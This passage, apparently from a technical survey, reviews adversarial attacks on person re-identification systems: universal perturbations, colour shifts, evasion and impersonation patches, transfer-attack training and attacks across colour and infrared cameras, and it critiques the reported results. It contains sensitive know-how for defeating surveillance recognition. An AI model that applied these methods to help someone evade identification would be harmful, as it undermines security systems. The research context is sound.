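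Ding and colleagues solve this by dividing the range of distances into bins and splitting each gallery picture's count between the two nearest bins. With bins 0.1 apart, a picture at a distance of 0.73 counts 0.7 towards the bin at 0.7 and 0.3 towards the bin at 0.8. If its distance grows to 0.74, the shares become 0.6 and 0.4. They then compute precision at each bin instead of at each rank, which gives a score that changes smoothly with every distance. During training, each picture in a batch of 32 serves once as the query, with the others as its gallery.

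The universal perturbation did about as much damage to the model it was trained on as perturbations computed separately for each picture. It cut a ResNet-50's mAP from 85.32% to 0.52% on Market-1501 and from 75.90% to 1.15% on DukeMTMC-reID. The gradients must therefore largely agree across pictures of different people in different clothes, since otherwise no single pattern could spoil nearly every search.

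The same pattern did much less damage to other networks. Ding and colleagues traced this to overfitting, meaning that the pattern relies on details of the one network it was trained on. Their remedy is a second term that doesn't involve any network:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_i \Bigl( (\partial_x x')_i^2 + (\partial_y x')_i^2 \Bigr)$$

Here ∂*ₓ* and ∂*ᵧ* are the differences between pixel *i* of the altered picture and its neighbours across and down. On a row of four identical grey pixels, a grainy pattern of +10, −10, +10, −10 produces three differences of 20, so the term is 3 × 400 = 1,200. The smoother pattern +10, +10, −10, −10 changes each pixel by the same amount but produces only one difference of 20, so the term is 400. The term therefore penalises fine grain more than broad shapes.

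The next table shows mAP drop rates in percent on DukeMTMC-reID. Ding and colleagues trained each pattern on ResNet-50 and tested it on all five networks.

| Objective | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | SENet-154 | ShuffleNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | 84.4 | 29.8 | 38.2 | 30.5 | 31.0 |
| Average precision | 98.5 | 33.6 | 49.4 | 21.9 | 30.3 |
| Average precision and smoothness | 92.1 | 76.0 | 81.5 | 71.3 | 71.7 |

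Attacking the whole ranked list helped a lot on ResNet-50 but made little consistent difference on the other four networks. Adding the smoothness term weakened the attack on ResNet-50 by about six points but greatly increased the damage to the others. In a test with a budget of 6/255, the drop rate on an unfamiliar network was 13.5% without the term, 47.0% at its best weight, and 45.1% at five times that weight.

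Patterns trained with the smoothness term have a shape like a human silhouette in the middle, and those from different networks share features such as dots. According to Ding and colleagues, the silhouette appears because the term applies to the altered picture, not to the pattern alone, and so pushes the changes towards places where pedestrian pictures already have edges.

Universal perturbations also work against video re-ID, in which a system searches with a short clip instead of a single image. The attacked models average the embeddings of a clip's frames. Averaging would partly cancel errors that varied randomly between frames, but the attacker adds the same pattern to every frame, so the errors should mostly point the same way and survive. On MARS, a video dataset of 1,261 people, the attack reduced a ResNet-50's mAP from 82.93% to 1.31%.

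### Adding a change of colour

Re-ID models are sensitive to colour shifts between cameras, where the same coat can look green in one camera's images and blue in another's. Yang, Weng and colleagues (2022) exploited this sensitivity in *Towards Robust Person Re-identification by Defending Against Universal Attackers* with an attack that combines a universal perturbation with a universal change of colour.

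The colour change is a function that replaces each colour with a slightly different one. Yang and colleagues lay a grid of 25 × 25 × 25 points over all combinations of red, green and blue, and train a shift for each point. A colour between grid points gets a blend of the surrounding shifts. The function changes a given shade of red in the same way wherever it occurs, for example by making it slightly more orange, so a red jacket changes colour evenly and the change moves with the jacket. A universal perturbation changes each position in the same way, whatever the image shows there. The attacker applies the colour function and then adds the perturbation, and their combined change must stay within 8/255.

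Yang and colleagues train both parts with a loss that pushes the altered picture away from a true match and towards the most distant picture of a different person in the batch. To make the attack less dependent on one set of cameras, they use a training procedure from their earlier paper, *Learning to Attack Real-World Models for Person Re-identification* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2021). They take a trial step on real pictures, measure how well the result attacks pictures of computer-generated people, then update the original attack with the gradients from both. The artificial pictures come from PersonX, which shows 410 figures from angles ten degrees apart. An update that helps only against one camera network's lighting or viewpoints should do badly on the artificial pictures and so have less influence.

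The table gives mAP in percent for attacks trained this way. IDE is a plain ResNet-50 re-ID model, and PCB is the six-part model.

| Attack made on | Target | No attack | Colour only | Perturbation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDE, Market-1501 | The same model | 78.2 | 18.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| PCB, Market-1501 | The same model | 76.7 | 23.9 | 14.7 | 4.6 |
| IDE, Market-1501 | PCB, Market-1501 | 76.7 | 22.4 | 60.4 | 26.6 |
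| PCB, Market-1501 | IDE, Market-1501 | 78.2 | 29.9 | 21.2 | 4.4 |
| IDE, Market-1501 | IDE, DukeMTMC-reID | 66.7 | 15.4 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

Changing colours by at most eight levels ruined most searches, which fits Gong and colleagues' observation that attacked queries tend to return people in the wrong colours. The colour change was weaker than the perturbation against IDE, the model it was made on, but it lost little strength when transferred to PCB, where the perturbation largely failed. This transfer was the only case where adding the perturbation made the colour attack worse, and the drop was slight. The two share one budget, so the perturbation may have used part of it on changes that PCB hardly responds to, leaving too little for the colour change.

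With both parts, the attack reduced mAP on Market-1501 to 70.5% at a budget of 1/255, 47.3% at 2/255, 7.5% at 4/255 and 0.4% at 8/255. Yang and colleagues could see the changes at 12/255, so they recommend 8/255. Mis-Ranking is much weaker at 8/255, where it left an mAP of 19.2% on the same IDE model. On AGW, a stronger model with an mAP of 88.2% without attack, Mis-Ranking left 57.1% at 8/255 and 13.2% at 16/255, whereas the combined attack left 0.5% at 8/255. Yang and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves, but the tests in the Mis-Ranking paper also show that its strength depends on a large budget.

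SSIM measures how similar two pictures are, and so indicates how visible an attack's changes are. On Market-1501, the combined attack scored 0.192 and Mis-Ranking 0.189. The difference is tiny, and the scores are hard to interpret because identical pictures score 1 and a change of at most eight levels would normally leave the score far above 0.2.

When Yang and colleagues tested the perturbation alone in 2021, they found that it often failed if an object hid part of the person or if the person's clothes already changed colour from one camera to another. Such pictures were uncommon in the training data. Yang and colleagues suggest that a defender could therefore cover part of each query or shift its colours before the search.

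Real training pictures also mattered. When Yang and colleagues replaced them with a second set of computer-generated people, the attack lowered mAP on Market-1501 only from 78.2% to 59.6%. But anyone can download real pedestrian datasets, so needing them is a small obstacle for an attacker.

### A network that makes patches

Universal perturbations, like other digital attacks, require access to the image file. A patch, which can change a small area of the image by any amount, is closer to something a person could carry. In March 2026, Claudel, Guo and Xing of Cranfield University published a generator for such patches in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*. Bedfordshire Police supported the project.

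Earlier patch attacks require a new optimisation for each person to be imitated. The Cranfield generator produces a patch in one pass from a source picture of the person who will carry the patch and a target picture of the person to imitate. A pretrained network such as ResNet-50 first extracts features from both pictures at three resolutions. The generator merges the coarsest features of the two, then enlarges the result to the size of the patch in four stages, adding finer features from the target picture along the way.

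During training, the program randomly warps and blurs the patch, then pastes it at a random place on the source picture so that the patch doesn't depend on an exact position. It then compares embeddings by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. The "pull" term is 1 minus the similarity between the patched picture and the target, so it falls as the two embeddings become more similar.

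The "push" term drives the patched picture away from the source. The printed formula seems to have a misplaced bracket. With the bracket moved, the formula is a triplet loss:

$$L_{\text{push}} = \max\bigl(0,\; \tau + \cos(z_{adv}, z_s) - \cos(z_{adv}, z_t)\bigr)$$

Here *z* stands for the embeddings of the patched picture (*adv*), the source (*s*) and the target (*t*), and τ is 0.3. The term is zero when the patched picture's similarity to the target exceeds its similarity to the source by at least 0.3. Claudel and colleagues describe a different rule, in which the push stops when the similarity to the source falls below τ. The training loss is the pull term plus half the push term. For evasion, the generator is trained only to minimise the patched picture's similarity to the source.

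The resulting patches have harsh textures that are difficult to print and easy to notice. To make natural-looking patches, Claudel and colleagues used a latent diffusion model, which turns random noise into a compact code and then decodes it into a realistic picture. Their generator adds a small change to the code before decoding. They leave the diffusion model unchanged and penalise large changes to the code, so the result looks like an ordinary picture.

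The evasion patches were trained against OSNet, a small network designed for re-ID, and then tested on a ResNet-50 that the attack's objective did not include. Both models were trained on Market-1501. The table gives mAP in percent.

| Query | OSNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 90 | 72 |
| Random patch | 75 | 68 |
| Adversarial patch | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Natural-looking patch | 5 | 43 |

The random patch serves as a control because any patch hides part of the person. It lowered OSNet's score by 15 points and ResNet-50's by only 4, so the adversarial patch's effect comes almost entirely from its content. The natural-looking patch also had an effect beyond covering the body, but it lost most of its effect on the unseen model. Claudel and colleagues attribute this loss to the need for realism, which limits what the patch can contain.

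Rank-1 for that last case is uncertain. Claudel and colleagues give 87% for the first result and 61% for the first ten, which is impossible because the first ten include the first. They probably swapped the two labels. With the labels swapped back, ResNet-50 without a patch has a rank-1 of 89% and an mAP of 72%, almost the same as Gong and colleagues' baseline on Market-1501. If so, rank-1 under the natural-looking patch was 61%. Either way, the system would still put the right person first in most searches. The test may also have been easier than the standard one, since OSNet's rank-1 without a patch was 100%, higher than the best published score of 96.2% in the 2020 survey.

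The near-zero scores came from a large patch with conspicuous texture. Making it three times smaller raised mAP from 0.3% to 60%, though Claudel and colleagues do not say whether they mean three times narrower or a third of the area. The smaller patch still lowered mAP more than the random patch, which left OSNet at 75%, but it no longer came close to hiding the person.

Claudel and colleagues pasted all these patches onto existing pictures. They do not report printing any and leave physical tests to future work. The random warping and blurring imitate some of what happens to a printed pattern, but not how cloth folds or how a printer changes colours. Earlier researchers had printed patterns and photographed people wearing them.

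### How to score an impersonation

Evasion has an obvious measure, because the same person's pictures either stay near the top of the ranking or don't. Impersonation is harder to score. Claudel and colleagues count an attack as successful when the cosine similarity between the patched picture and the target exceeds a threshold, and report success rates of 54% for a ResNet-50 and 27% for FaceNet, a face recognition network. The averages behind these rates, in percent, are:

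| | Similarity to source | Similarity to target | Similarity to a random person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no patch | 85 | 66 | 68 |
| ResNet-50, patch | 76 | 77 | 66 |
| FaceNet, no patch | 75 | 18 | 20 |
| FaceNet, patch | 69 | 48 | 22 |

The patches specifically increase similarity to the chosen person. On ResNet-50, it rose by 11 points, while similarity to random people fell by 2. But random people already had a similarity of 68% without any patch, so the success rate depends heavily on where the threshold lies between 68% and 77%. Claudel and colleagues do not give the threshold. They use the same symbol for it, τ, as for the training margin of 0.3, but a threshold of 0.3 would count almost any two people as a match on ResNet-50.

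Suppose, for illustration, that individual similarities spread around these averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The same patches would then have any of these success rates:

| Threshold | Patched pictures that match the target | Random strangers who match without a patch |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 92% | 34% |
| 77% | 50% | 4% |
| 85% | 5% | almost none |

A system whose threshold matches a third of all strangers would be unusable, so a 92% attack success rate at that threshold would mean little. For a watch-list, a study should first set the threshold so that strangers rarely pass, for example one in a thousand, and then report how many attacks pass it.

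A threshold also leaves out similarity to the person's own pictures. On FaceNet, the patched pictures were on average much more similar to the source (69%) than to the target (48%), and the network's accuracy was still 76%, down from 98%. So an attack can count as a successful impersonation even if the system would still rank the right person first. On ResNet-50, the average similarities to source and target were almost equal, so the outcome of a search would often depend on small differences between pictures. The average patch was not strong enough to switch off the push term on either network, under either interpretation of that term.

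Rank-1 doesn't require choosing a threshold. In a search with the patched picture, the attack succeeds if the closest gallery picture shows the target. That picture must be closer than every gallery picture of the person in the patched picture or of anyone else. This is a stricter test in a large gallery, and it corresponds to what an operator would see.

Wang, Guo and colleagues report rank-1 scores of between 45.0% (TransReID) and 78.6% (AlignedReID) for their targeted attacks on Market-1501. These scores look much better than the Cranfield ones, but they measure something different. The researchers alter several pictures for each target and check whether the closest altered picture has the same target. A high score shows that pictures with a shared target end up near each other, but they may still be far from any real picture of that person.

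Claudel and colleagues' comparison with earlier attacks has similar problems. They list a success rate of 26.7% for their patch, 9.1% for adversarial glasses and 4.7% for an adversarial hat, but write that their method performs slightly worse than the best existing ones. They report testing impersonation on CelebA-HQ, a dataset of celebrity faces, and leave targeted attacks on large re-ID datasets for future work. Their evidence that a patch can make one pedestrian pass for another is therefore much weaker than their evidence that it can hide a pedestrian.

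## Tests on unknown models, datasets and camera types

An attack on an unknown re-ID model may have to transfer to an architecture different from the surrogate's, to queries from cameras the attacker has no footage from, and to a target trained on footage from yet another set of cameras. Tests of attacks on image classifiers usually change only the architecture.

Bian and colleagues tested these differences separately with their meta transferable generative attack (MTGA), a generator that alters queries within a budget of 8/255. They used three surrogates, all trained on DukeMTMC-reID. In the table, "familiar" architectures are those of the surrogates, and "new" ones are those of eight other re-ID models. VIPeR is an older dataset with only two pictures of each of its 632 people. The scores are mean mAP in percent.

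| Queries | Target trained on | Architecture | No attack | MTGA | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DukeMTMC-reID | DukeMTMC-reID | New | 65.0 | 7.7 | 88.2 |
| DukeMTMC-reID | Market-1501 | New | 21.6 | 8.7 | 59.7 |
| Market-1501 | Market-1501 | Familiar | 77.6 | 24.9 | 67.9 |
| Market-1501 | Market-1501 | New | 76.7 | 23.3 | 69.6 |
| VIPeR | Market-1501 | Familiar | 38.0 | 21.0 | 44.7 |
| VIPeR | Market-1501 | New | 38.0 | 18.5 | 51.3 |

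The attack worked about as well on new architectures as on familiar ones. On Market-1501, the drop rate was 67.9% for the familiar architectures and 69.6% for the new ones. The two groups contain different shares of transformers, which resist the attack better, but the rates are also almost equal among convolutional networks alone (75% and 76%).

The attack weakened much more on images from new cameras. Against the same eight architectures, the drop rate was 88.2% when queries and targets both came from DukeMTMC-reID and 69.6% when both came from Market-1501, which the generator was not trained on.

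A mismatch between the query's cameras and the target's training data is harder to assess because it lowers accuracy even without an attack. On DukeMTMC-reID queries, the eight models scored 65.0% when trained on that dataset and 21.6% when trained on Market-1501. The attack reduced these scores to 7.7% and 8.7%. The 59.7% drop rate for the models trained on Market-1501 mostly reflects their low initial accuracy rather than resistance to the attack.

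The last row, in which the model, dataset and camera type all differ, comes closest to an attack on an unknown camera network. The practical effect of its 18.5% mAP is unclear because Bian and colleagues report no other metric for these tests. A VIPeR query has only one correct match, so its average precision is 1 divided by the rank of that match. The mean could be 18.5% because the true match ranks fifth or sixth in every search, or because it ranks first in 18.5% of searches and far down in the rest. An operator who checks the first ten results would find everyone in the first case and few people in the second.

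### How MTGA trains for transfer

MTGA takes its generator and discriminator from Mis-Ranking but trains them differently. Its main loss pushes the embedding of the altered picture away from that of the clean picture, as in the self-metric attack. A generator trained against one surrogate can lower this loss with changes that don't work on any other model. To prevent this, MTGA simulates transfer attacks during training and updates the generator according to how well they transfer.

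The surrogates are IDE (the plain ResNet-50 model), PCB (the six-part model) and a vision transformer. The training pictures come from DukeMTMC-reID, MSMT17 and CUHK03, another pedestrian dataset. For each simulated attack, the program draws two different surrogates and two different datasets. Suppose it draws IDE with pictures from MSMT17, then PCB with pictures from CUHK03. It copies the generator and updates the copy once to attack IDE better. It then attacks PCB with the updated copy and records the loss. After five such simulations, the program updates the original generator to lower the average recorded loss.

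A short calculation shows what this procedure favours. Write θ for the generator's parameters, *L*₁ and *L*₂ for the losses on the first and second surrogate, *g*₁ and *g*₂ for their gradients, and η for the size of the trial update. For a small update,

$$L_2(\theta - \eta g_1) \approx L_2(\theta) - \eta\, g_1 \cdot g_2$$

The first term falls when the attack on the second surrogate improves. The product *g*₁ · *g*₂ is large when the same change to the generator helps against both surrogates. Minimising the whole expression therefore favours improvements that transfer between the surrogates.

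Three surrogates cannot represent every architecture, so MTGA also erases random parts of the perturbation before attacking the second surrogate. It divides the picture into cells of 16 by 16 pixels and, in 80% of cases, removes the perturbation from a fifth of them, or about six of the 32 cells in a picture of 128 by 64 pixels. Different networks rely on different parts of the body. The erasing encourages the generator to spread its changes over the whole person, because changes concentrated on one part will often be lost.

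The last step imitates targets that learned from other cameras. Many re-ID networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature *f* using a mean μ and a spread σ stored during training:

$$\hat f = \gamma\,\frac{f-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The stored values depend on the training pictures, while γ and β are learned constants. MTGA blends the second surrogate's stored values with values computed from the other dataset in the simulation. For example, if a feature is 5, the stored mean is 1 and the stored spread is 2, then with γ = 1 and β = 0 the layer outputs (5 − 1)/2 = 2. If the other dataset has a mean of 3 and a spread of 4, an equal blend gives a mean of 2 and a spread of 3, and the output becomes (5 − 2)/3 = 1. This changes the picture's embedding without training another network. The program draws a new blend each time, usually taking 35% to 65% from the stored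 values.

All this raises the training time from 4.0 to 11.2 hours. The finished generator runs as fast as one trained in the ordinary way.

### How much of the lead comes from the method

Bian and colleagues retrained eight earlier attacks on one surrogate (IDE) and one dataset (DukeMTMC-reID). On Market-1501 with new architectures, the best of them was PDCL-Attack, a generator designed to fool classifiers, with a drop rate of 49.5%. MTGA's drop rate was 20 points higher, at 69.6%, but MTGA was trained with three surrogates and three datasets. Bian and colleagues therefore also trained three of the earlier attacks with these surrogates and datasets. The table gives drop rates in percent.

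| Attack | One surrogate, one dataset | Three of each |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation by Yang, Weng and colleagues | 22.3 | 46.9 |
| Mis-Ranking | 43.8 | 59.1 |
| MUAP | 48.1 | 62.0 |
| Generator with MTGA's loss, ordinary training | 40.2 | 64.0 |
| MTGA | | 69.6 |

With equal resources, the lead shrinks to 7.6 points. On VIPeR, it also shrinks to 7.6 points, from 11.3. When all the models and images come from DukeMTMC-reID, MTGA is only 3 points ahead of Mis-Ranking.

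The last two rows show that extra surrogates and datasets raised the ordinary generator's drop rate by 23.8 points, and that MTGA's special training added another 5.6. The simulated attacks alone reached 64.5%, almost the same as ordinary training with three surrogates. Erasing raised this to 66.7%, and blending the normalisation values raised it to 69.6%. Erasing and blending take place in the second half of a simulation, so the ordinary generator presumably lacked both. If so, they account for nearly all of MTGA's advantage over ordinary training. An attacker with limited time would gain more from collecting models and datasets than from refining the training procedure.

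Bian and colleagues tested these parts only on Market-1501 queries, against target models trained on Market-1501. They therefore did not measure how much blending helps in the case it is meant for, when the target model was trained on images from different cameras than the queries.

When Bian and colleagues compared MTGA with the attack by Yang, Weng and colleagues, they removed that attack's universal colour change to compare only the perturbations. In the original tests, the colour change transferred from IDE to PCB much better than the perturbation did, so the full attack might come much closer to MTGA, or even beat it.

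An attacker who correctly guesses the target's architecture may do better with an attack made for that architecture than with one trained on several surrogates. MTGA, which trains on several surrogates, reduced the mAP of an IDE model trained on Market-1501 to 10.8%. The perturbation by Yang and colleagues, trained only on IDE, reduced it to 4.2%, and PDCL-Attack reduced it to 7.4%.

MTGA's changes are about as visible as those of competing attacks. On DukeMTMC-reID, its altered images had an average SSIM of 0.935, against 0.951 for Mis-Ranking and 0.838 for the perturbation by Yang and colleagues. These values make it more likely that the scores near 0.19 in Yang and colleagues' paper came from an error or an unusual way of computing SSIM.

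### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels first and larger regions in later layers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into tiles and can relate any tile to any other from the first layer. The next table gives the mAP, in percent, of the eight new models, all trained on Market-1501. TransReID and PAT are transformers, and the other six are convolutional.

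| Target | Market-1501, no attack | Market-1501, MTGA | VIPeR, no attack | VIPeR, MTGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOT | 85.4 | 24.3 | 32.7 | 14.9 |
| LSRO | 77.2 | 14.2 | 33.5 | 10.3 |
| MuDeep | 49.9 | 6.2 | 25.8 | 9.6 |
| AlignedReID | 79.1 | 27.7 | 35.3 | 18.9 |
| MGN | 82.1 | 24.0 | 35.8 | 15.8 |
| HACNN | 75.2 | 11.5 | 29.0 | 10.8 |
| TransReID | 86.6 | 37.9 | 56.2 | 31.3 |
| PAT | 78.4 | 40.5 | 56.0 | 36.1 |

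On Market-1501, the convolutional models lost between 65% and 88% of their mAP, while the transformers TransReID and PAT lost 56% and 48%. On VIPeR, the attacked transformers scored about as well as the convolutional models did without an attack. When a model must work on unfamiliar cameras, the choice of architecture can therefore affect accuracy as much as an attack does.

However, TransReID was not really an unknown architecture, because Bian and colleagues took their transformer surrogate from the paper that introduced it. A Market-1501 version of the surrogate fell from 86.5% to 38.4% under MTGA, almost exactly like TransReID. PAT is built on the same kind of transformer. The result therefore shows how an attack trained on one transformer works on similar transformers. Without a transformer among the surrogates, the attack is probably much weaker. The ordinary generator trained only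 on IDE left TransReID with an mAP of 68.4% and PAT with 63.1%, a loss of about a fifth in both cases.

Similarity to the surrogates explains only part of the pattern. BOT uses a ResNet, like IDE, yet it kept more of its accuracy than LSRO, which uses a DenseNet, and MuDeep, which uses an Inception network. No surrogate used a DenseNet or an Inception network.

Bian and colleagues also attacked two models that had been trained on large picture collections before their re-ID training. PASS is a transformer that was first trained on unlabelled pictures of pedestrians. CLIP-ReID starts from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pictures and their captions. On Market-1501, MTGA cut the mAP of PASS from 92.2% to 15.9% and that of CLIP-ReID from 89.6% to 46.8%.

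PASS's drop in accuracy shows that using a transformer does not by itself protect a model. CLIP's more varied training images may have helped CLIP-ReID, but the two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't confirm it. Even CLIP-ReID's rank-1 accuracy fell from 95.5% to 53.7%, which means nearly half of all searches ranked the wrong person first.

All these targets date from 2023 or earlier. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, although published in 2026, tested its pedestrian patches only on the older OSNet and ResNet-50.

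### An attack that looks for flat ground

In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack*, Peng, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether their attack, ResPA, transfers to transformers without using a transformer as a surrogate. ResPA computes a separate perturbation for each image on a ResNet-50.

ResPA is based on an explanation of why attacks fail to transfer from the surrogate model to the target. The surrogate's loss is like a landscape in which each point is a slightly different version of the image and the height is the loss. The attacker climbs to a high point. The target's landscape is similar but slightly shifted, so an image on a narrow peak in the surrogate's landscape may be in a valley in the target's. An image on a broad plateau is more likely to have a high loss on the target too.

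To find such plateaus, ResPA also measures the gradient at a second point nearby. It keeps a running average of earlier gradients and subtracts this average from the current gradient. It then moves the picture a short distance against the difference, measures the gradient there, and blends the two gradients, weighting the second by 0.6 and the original by 0.4. It repeats this for five randomly shifted copies of the picture and averages the results. The rest resembles I-FGSM with momentum and uses ten signed steps of 1.6 levels each. The budget is 16/255, twice that of MTGA.

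These are the mAP scores on Market-1501, in percent:

| Target | Type | No attack | ResPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional | 73.6 | 11.1 |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 72.6 | 16.0 |
| Swin | Transformer | 78.9 | 25.7 |
| Swin v2 | Transformer | 77.7 | 22.3 |

The transformers again kept more of their accuracy, but by a smaller margin than with MTGA, and both still became poor at retrieval. Mean rank-1 accuracy over the four targets fell from 90.8% to 26.5%. An attacker with only a ResNet-50 can therefore seriously reduce a transformer's accuracy if the budget is large enough.

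It is doubtful whether ResPA's way of choosing the second point helps. TPA, an earlier attack that also seeks flat regions, left a mean rank-1 of 27.0% and a mean mAP of 19.2%, compared with 26.5% and 18.8% for ResPA. Plain momentum left 45.3% and 32.7%, so looking for flat regions does seem to help. Peng and colleagues based their attack on the labels that the surrogate predicted, but in white-box tests on re-ID, attacks on distances generally did more damage. An obvious next test would be to combine the search for flat regions with an attack on distances.

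### The choice of surrogate

A target may seem safe only because the attacker used an unsuitable surrogate. In *Meta Generative Attack on Person Reidentification*, Subramanyam (2023) trained an earlier generator with simulated transfer between datasets. The perturbation budget was 16/255 in most tests. The attack was trained on Market-1501 and MSMT17 and tested on DukeMTMC-reID. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it cut another ResNet-50's mAP from 58.9% to 5.8%, but HACNN's only from 63.2% to 43.1%. HACNN's mAP fell to 4.8% when the surrogate was AlignedReID and to 4.0% when it was PCB.

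Subramanyam suggests that ResNet-50 is too basic a model and that HACNN is built from different units. This can't be the full explanation, because AlignedReID and PCB normally contain a ResNet-50. Bian and colleagues also found that Mis-Ranking trained on IDE, another ResNet-50, cut HACNN from 60.2% to 8.8% on DukeMTMC-reID with half the budget. How the surrogate and generator were trained seems to matter at least as much as the pair of architectures, so a single failed transfer is weak evidence that a target is robust.

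Simulated transfer between datasets helped much more here than in MTGA. Without it, the attack from ResNet-50 left the other ResNet-50 with an mAP of 18.0% instead of 5.8%. But the simulation also gave the generator a second dataset, so part of the improvement may have come from the extra pictures.

Subramanyam also tried an attack without labelled pictures. The generator treats an altered copy of a picture as the same person and the other pictures in the batch as different people. It also hides the pixels the surrogate responds to most strongly, which should make the attack less dependent on that surrogate. After training on MSMT17, this attack cut the mAP of OSNet on Market-1501 from 82.6% to 36.5%, compared with 24.5% when labels were used.

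### Attacking descriptions of clothing

A surrogate with broader training might replace several narrow ones. *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added CLIP to an ordinary re-ID surrogate. CLIP embeds pictures and sentences in the same space, so that a picture lies close to a sentence describing it.

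The AP-Attack method starts from a sentence about a pedestrian with five blanks, for upper clothing, lower clothing, hairstyle, shoes and carried items. Five small networks convert CLIP's embedding of a picture into five artificial words, one for each blank. Each artificial word is a list of numbers that CLIP can process like the numerical form of a real word. The networks learn to fill the blanks so that the complete sentence matches the picture.

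The generator then learns to alter the picture so that all five words change. For each blank, write *s* for the clean picture's word, *s′* for the altered picture's word, *sₙ* for the least similar word in the batch and *m* for a margin. The loss is

$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; m + \lVert s' - s_n \rVert - \lVert s' - s \rVert\bigr)$$

The loss falls as the altered image's word moves away from the original word and towards the least similar one. A similar loss applies to the surrogate re-ID model's embedding.

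The attack uses five words because an attack on the whole embedding may concentrate on the most distinctive feature, such as a red coat. A target model that gives more weight to shoes or bags would then still recognise the person. This approach suits re-ID particularly well because the same five blanks apply to nearly every pedestrian, whereas no such list would fit both a car and a dog. But the five small networks are trained only to make the complete sentence match the picture. Nothing directly ensures that the word in the blank for shoes describes the shoes, so the attack may not separate these features as neatly as the sentence suggests.

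Bian and colleagues report a mean drop rate 22.9% higher than that of earlier methods on new architectures and datasets. As with MTGA, part of this lead may come from better resources, since CLIP's 400 million training images would probably help other attacks too.

### Colour, near-infrared and thermal cameras

At night, many surveillance cameras switch to near-infrared and record reflected lamplight that people can't see. Thermal cameras record the heat that bodies and objects give off. Cross-modality re-ID matches colour pictures with near-infrared or thermal ones. The model can't use colour to match them, so attacks that rely on changing colour lose an important advantage.

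Gong, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modality Perturbation Synergy Attack for Person Re-identification*, trained a universal perturbation for both types of picture. They first add the pattern to a batch of colour pictures and compute the loss

$$L_{\text{colour}} = \max\bigl(0,\; \rho + \lVert f(x+\eta) - c_{\text{other}} \rVert - \lVert f(x+\eta) - c_{\text{same}} \rVert\bigr)$$

Here η is the pattern, *c*ₛₐₘₑ is the average embedding of the same person's infrared pictures, *c*ₒₜₕₑᵣ is the average embedding of another person's pictures after conversion to grey, and ρ is 0.5. Lowering the loss moves the colour picture away from its infrared matches. (The printed update adds the gradient instead of subtracting it, which would raise the loss. This is presumably a misprint.)

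After one signed step, the attack adds the updated pattern to a batch of infrared pictures and takes the next step with the roles of colour and infrared reversed. Momentum carries gradients from one type of picture over to the other. The attack also turns about a fifth of the pictures grey at random, since grey versions of colour pictures look more like infrared ones.

The table gives the mAP, in percent, of the models AGW and DEEN before and after the attack, which has a budget of 8/255. SYSU-MM01 and LLCM contain near-infrared images, and RegDB contains thermal ones.

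| Dataset and model | Colour query | Infrared or thermal query |
|---|---|---|
| SYSU-MM01, AGW | 47.7 → 1.4 | 63.0 → 1.2 |
| RegDB, AGW | 66.4 → 3.9 | 65.9 → 3.5 |
| LLCM, DEEN | 65.8 → 12.5 | 63.0 → 12.2 |

These are white-box results, because the pattern was trained on the same model that it attacked. Much of the damage also doesn't depend on connecting the two types of picture. On infrared and thermal queries, an ordinary universal perturbation without the special steps left AGW with an mAP of 4.8% on SYSU-MM01 and 6.9% on RegDB. Gong and colleagues offer a proof that training on both types together is better, but it assumes a convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl), and the loss of a neural network is not convex.

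The transfer tests are more limited. On SYSU-MM01, a pattern made on AGW reduced the mAP of DDAG, another cross-modality model, to 3.4%, compared with 1.8% for a pattern made on DDAG itself. Transfer between these two models is almost complete, but both were trained on the same dataset. Gong and colleagues also moved patterns between SYSU-MM01 and RegDB, where their patterns worked better than the combined colour attack by Yang, Weng and colleagues. They describe transfer to unknown camera types as an open problem.

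*Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks and Ranking Disruption for Visible-Infrared Person Re-Identification* (Yang et al., 2024) describes an attack meant to increase the differences between visible and infrared features. Yang et al. report that it works against several systems on the SYSU-MM01 and RegDB datasets.

Attackers may not even know which camera types a system combines. Bian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Modality Unified Attack for Omni-Modality Person Re-Identification*, trained a separate generator for each type of picture, with the aim of attacking any combination of them. Their surrogate accepts colour, near-infrared and thermal pictures through separate branches. During training, they sometimes send a picture through the wrong branch to imitate models that place different camera types in a common embedding space. These are the mean mAP drop rates on unknown models:

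| Search | Drop rate |
|---|---|
| Colour query, colour gallery (Market-1501) | 55.9% |
| Colour query, near-infrared gallery (LLCM) | 24.4% |
| Near-infrared query, colour gallery (LLCM) | 49.0% |
| All three types combined in query and gallery | 62.7% |

The four rates come from different datasets and models, so they can't be used to rank the camera types by vulnerability. The highest rate comes from the easiest transfer, to only two models that used the same dataset and three camera types as the surrogate. For near-infrared queries, attacks designed only for matching colour with infrared did slightly better than the unified attack.

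The most informative rate is 24.4%, which means that the attacked systems kept, on average, about three quarters of their accuracy when searching for a colour picture among near-infrared ones. Gong and colleagues' pattern, made with full access to DEEN, cut mAP by 81% for the same kind of search on the same dataset. The target models differ, but the gap is so large that the white-box result is a poor guide to what an attacker without such access could achieve.

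Both studies alter the digital files. *Generative Adversarial Patches for Physical Attacks on Cross-Modal Pedestrian Re-Identification* (2024) instead uses patches that a person can carry.

### Attacks that only query the target

In principle, an attacker who can use the search system needs no surrogate. They can submit a picture, look at the results, change the picture and try again. This works well against classifiers that report their confidence. If a small change to a few pixels lowers the confidence from 0.8312 to 0.8309, the attacker knows that the change helped. They can estimate the gradient by testing many such changes, without seeing the model.

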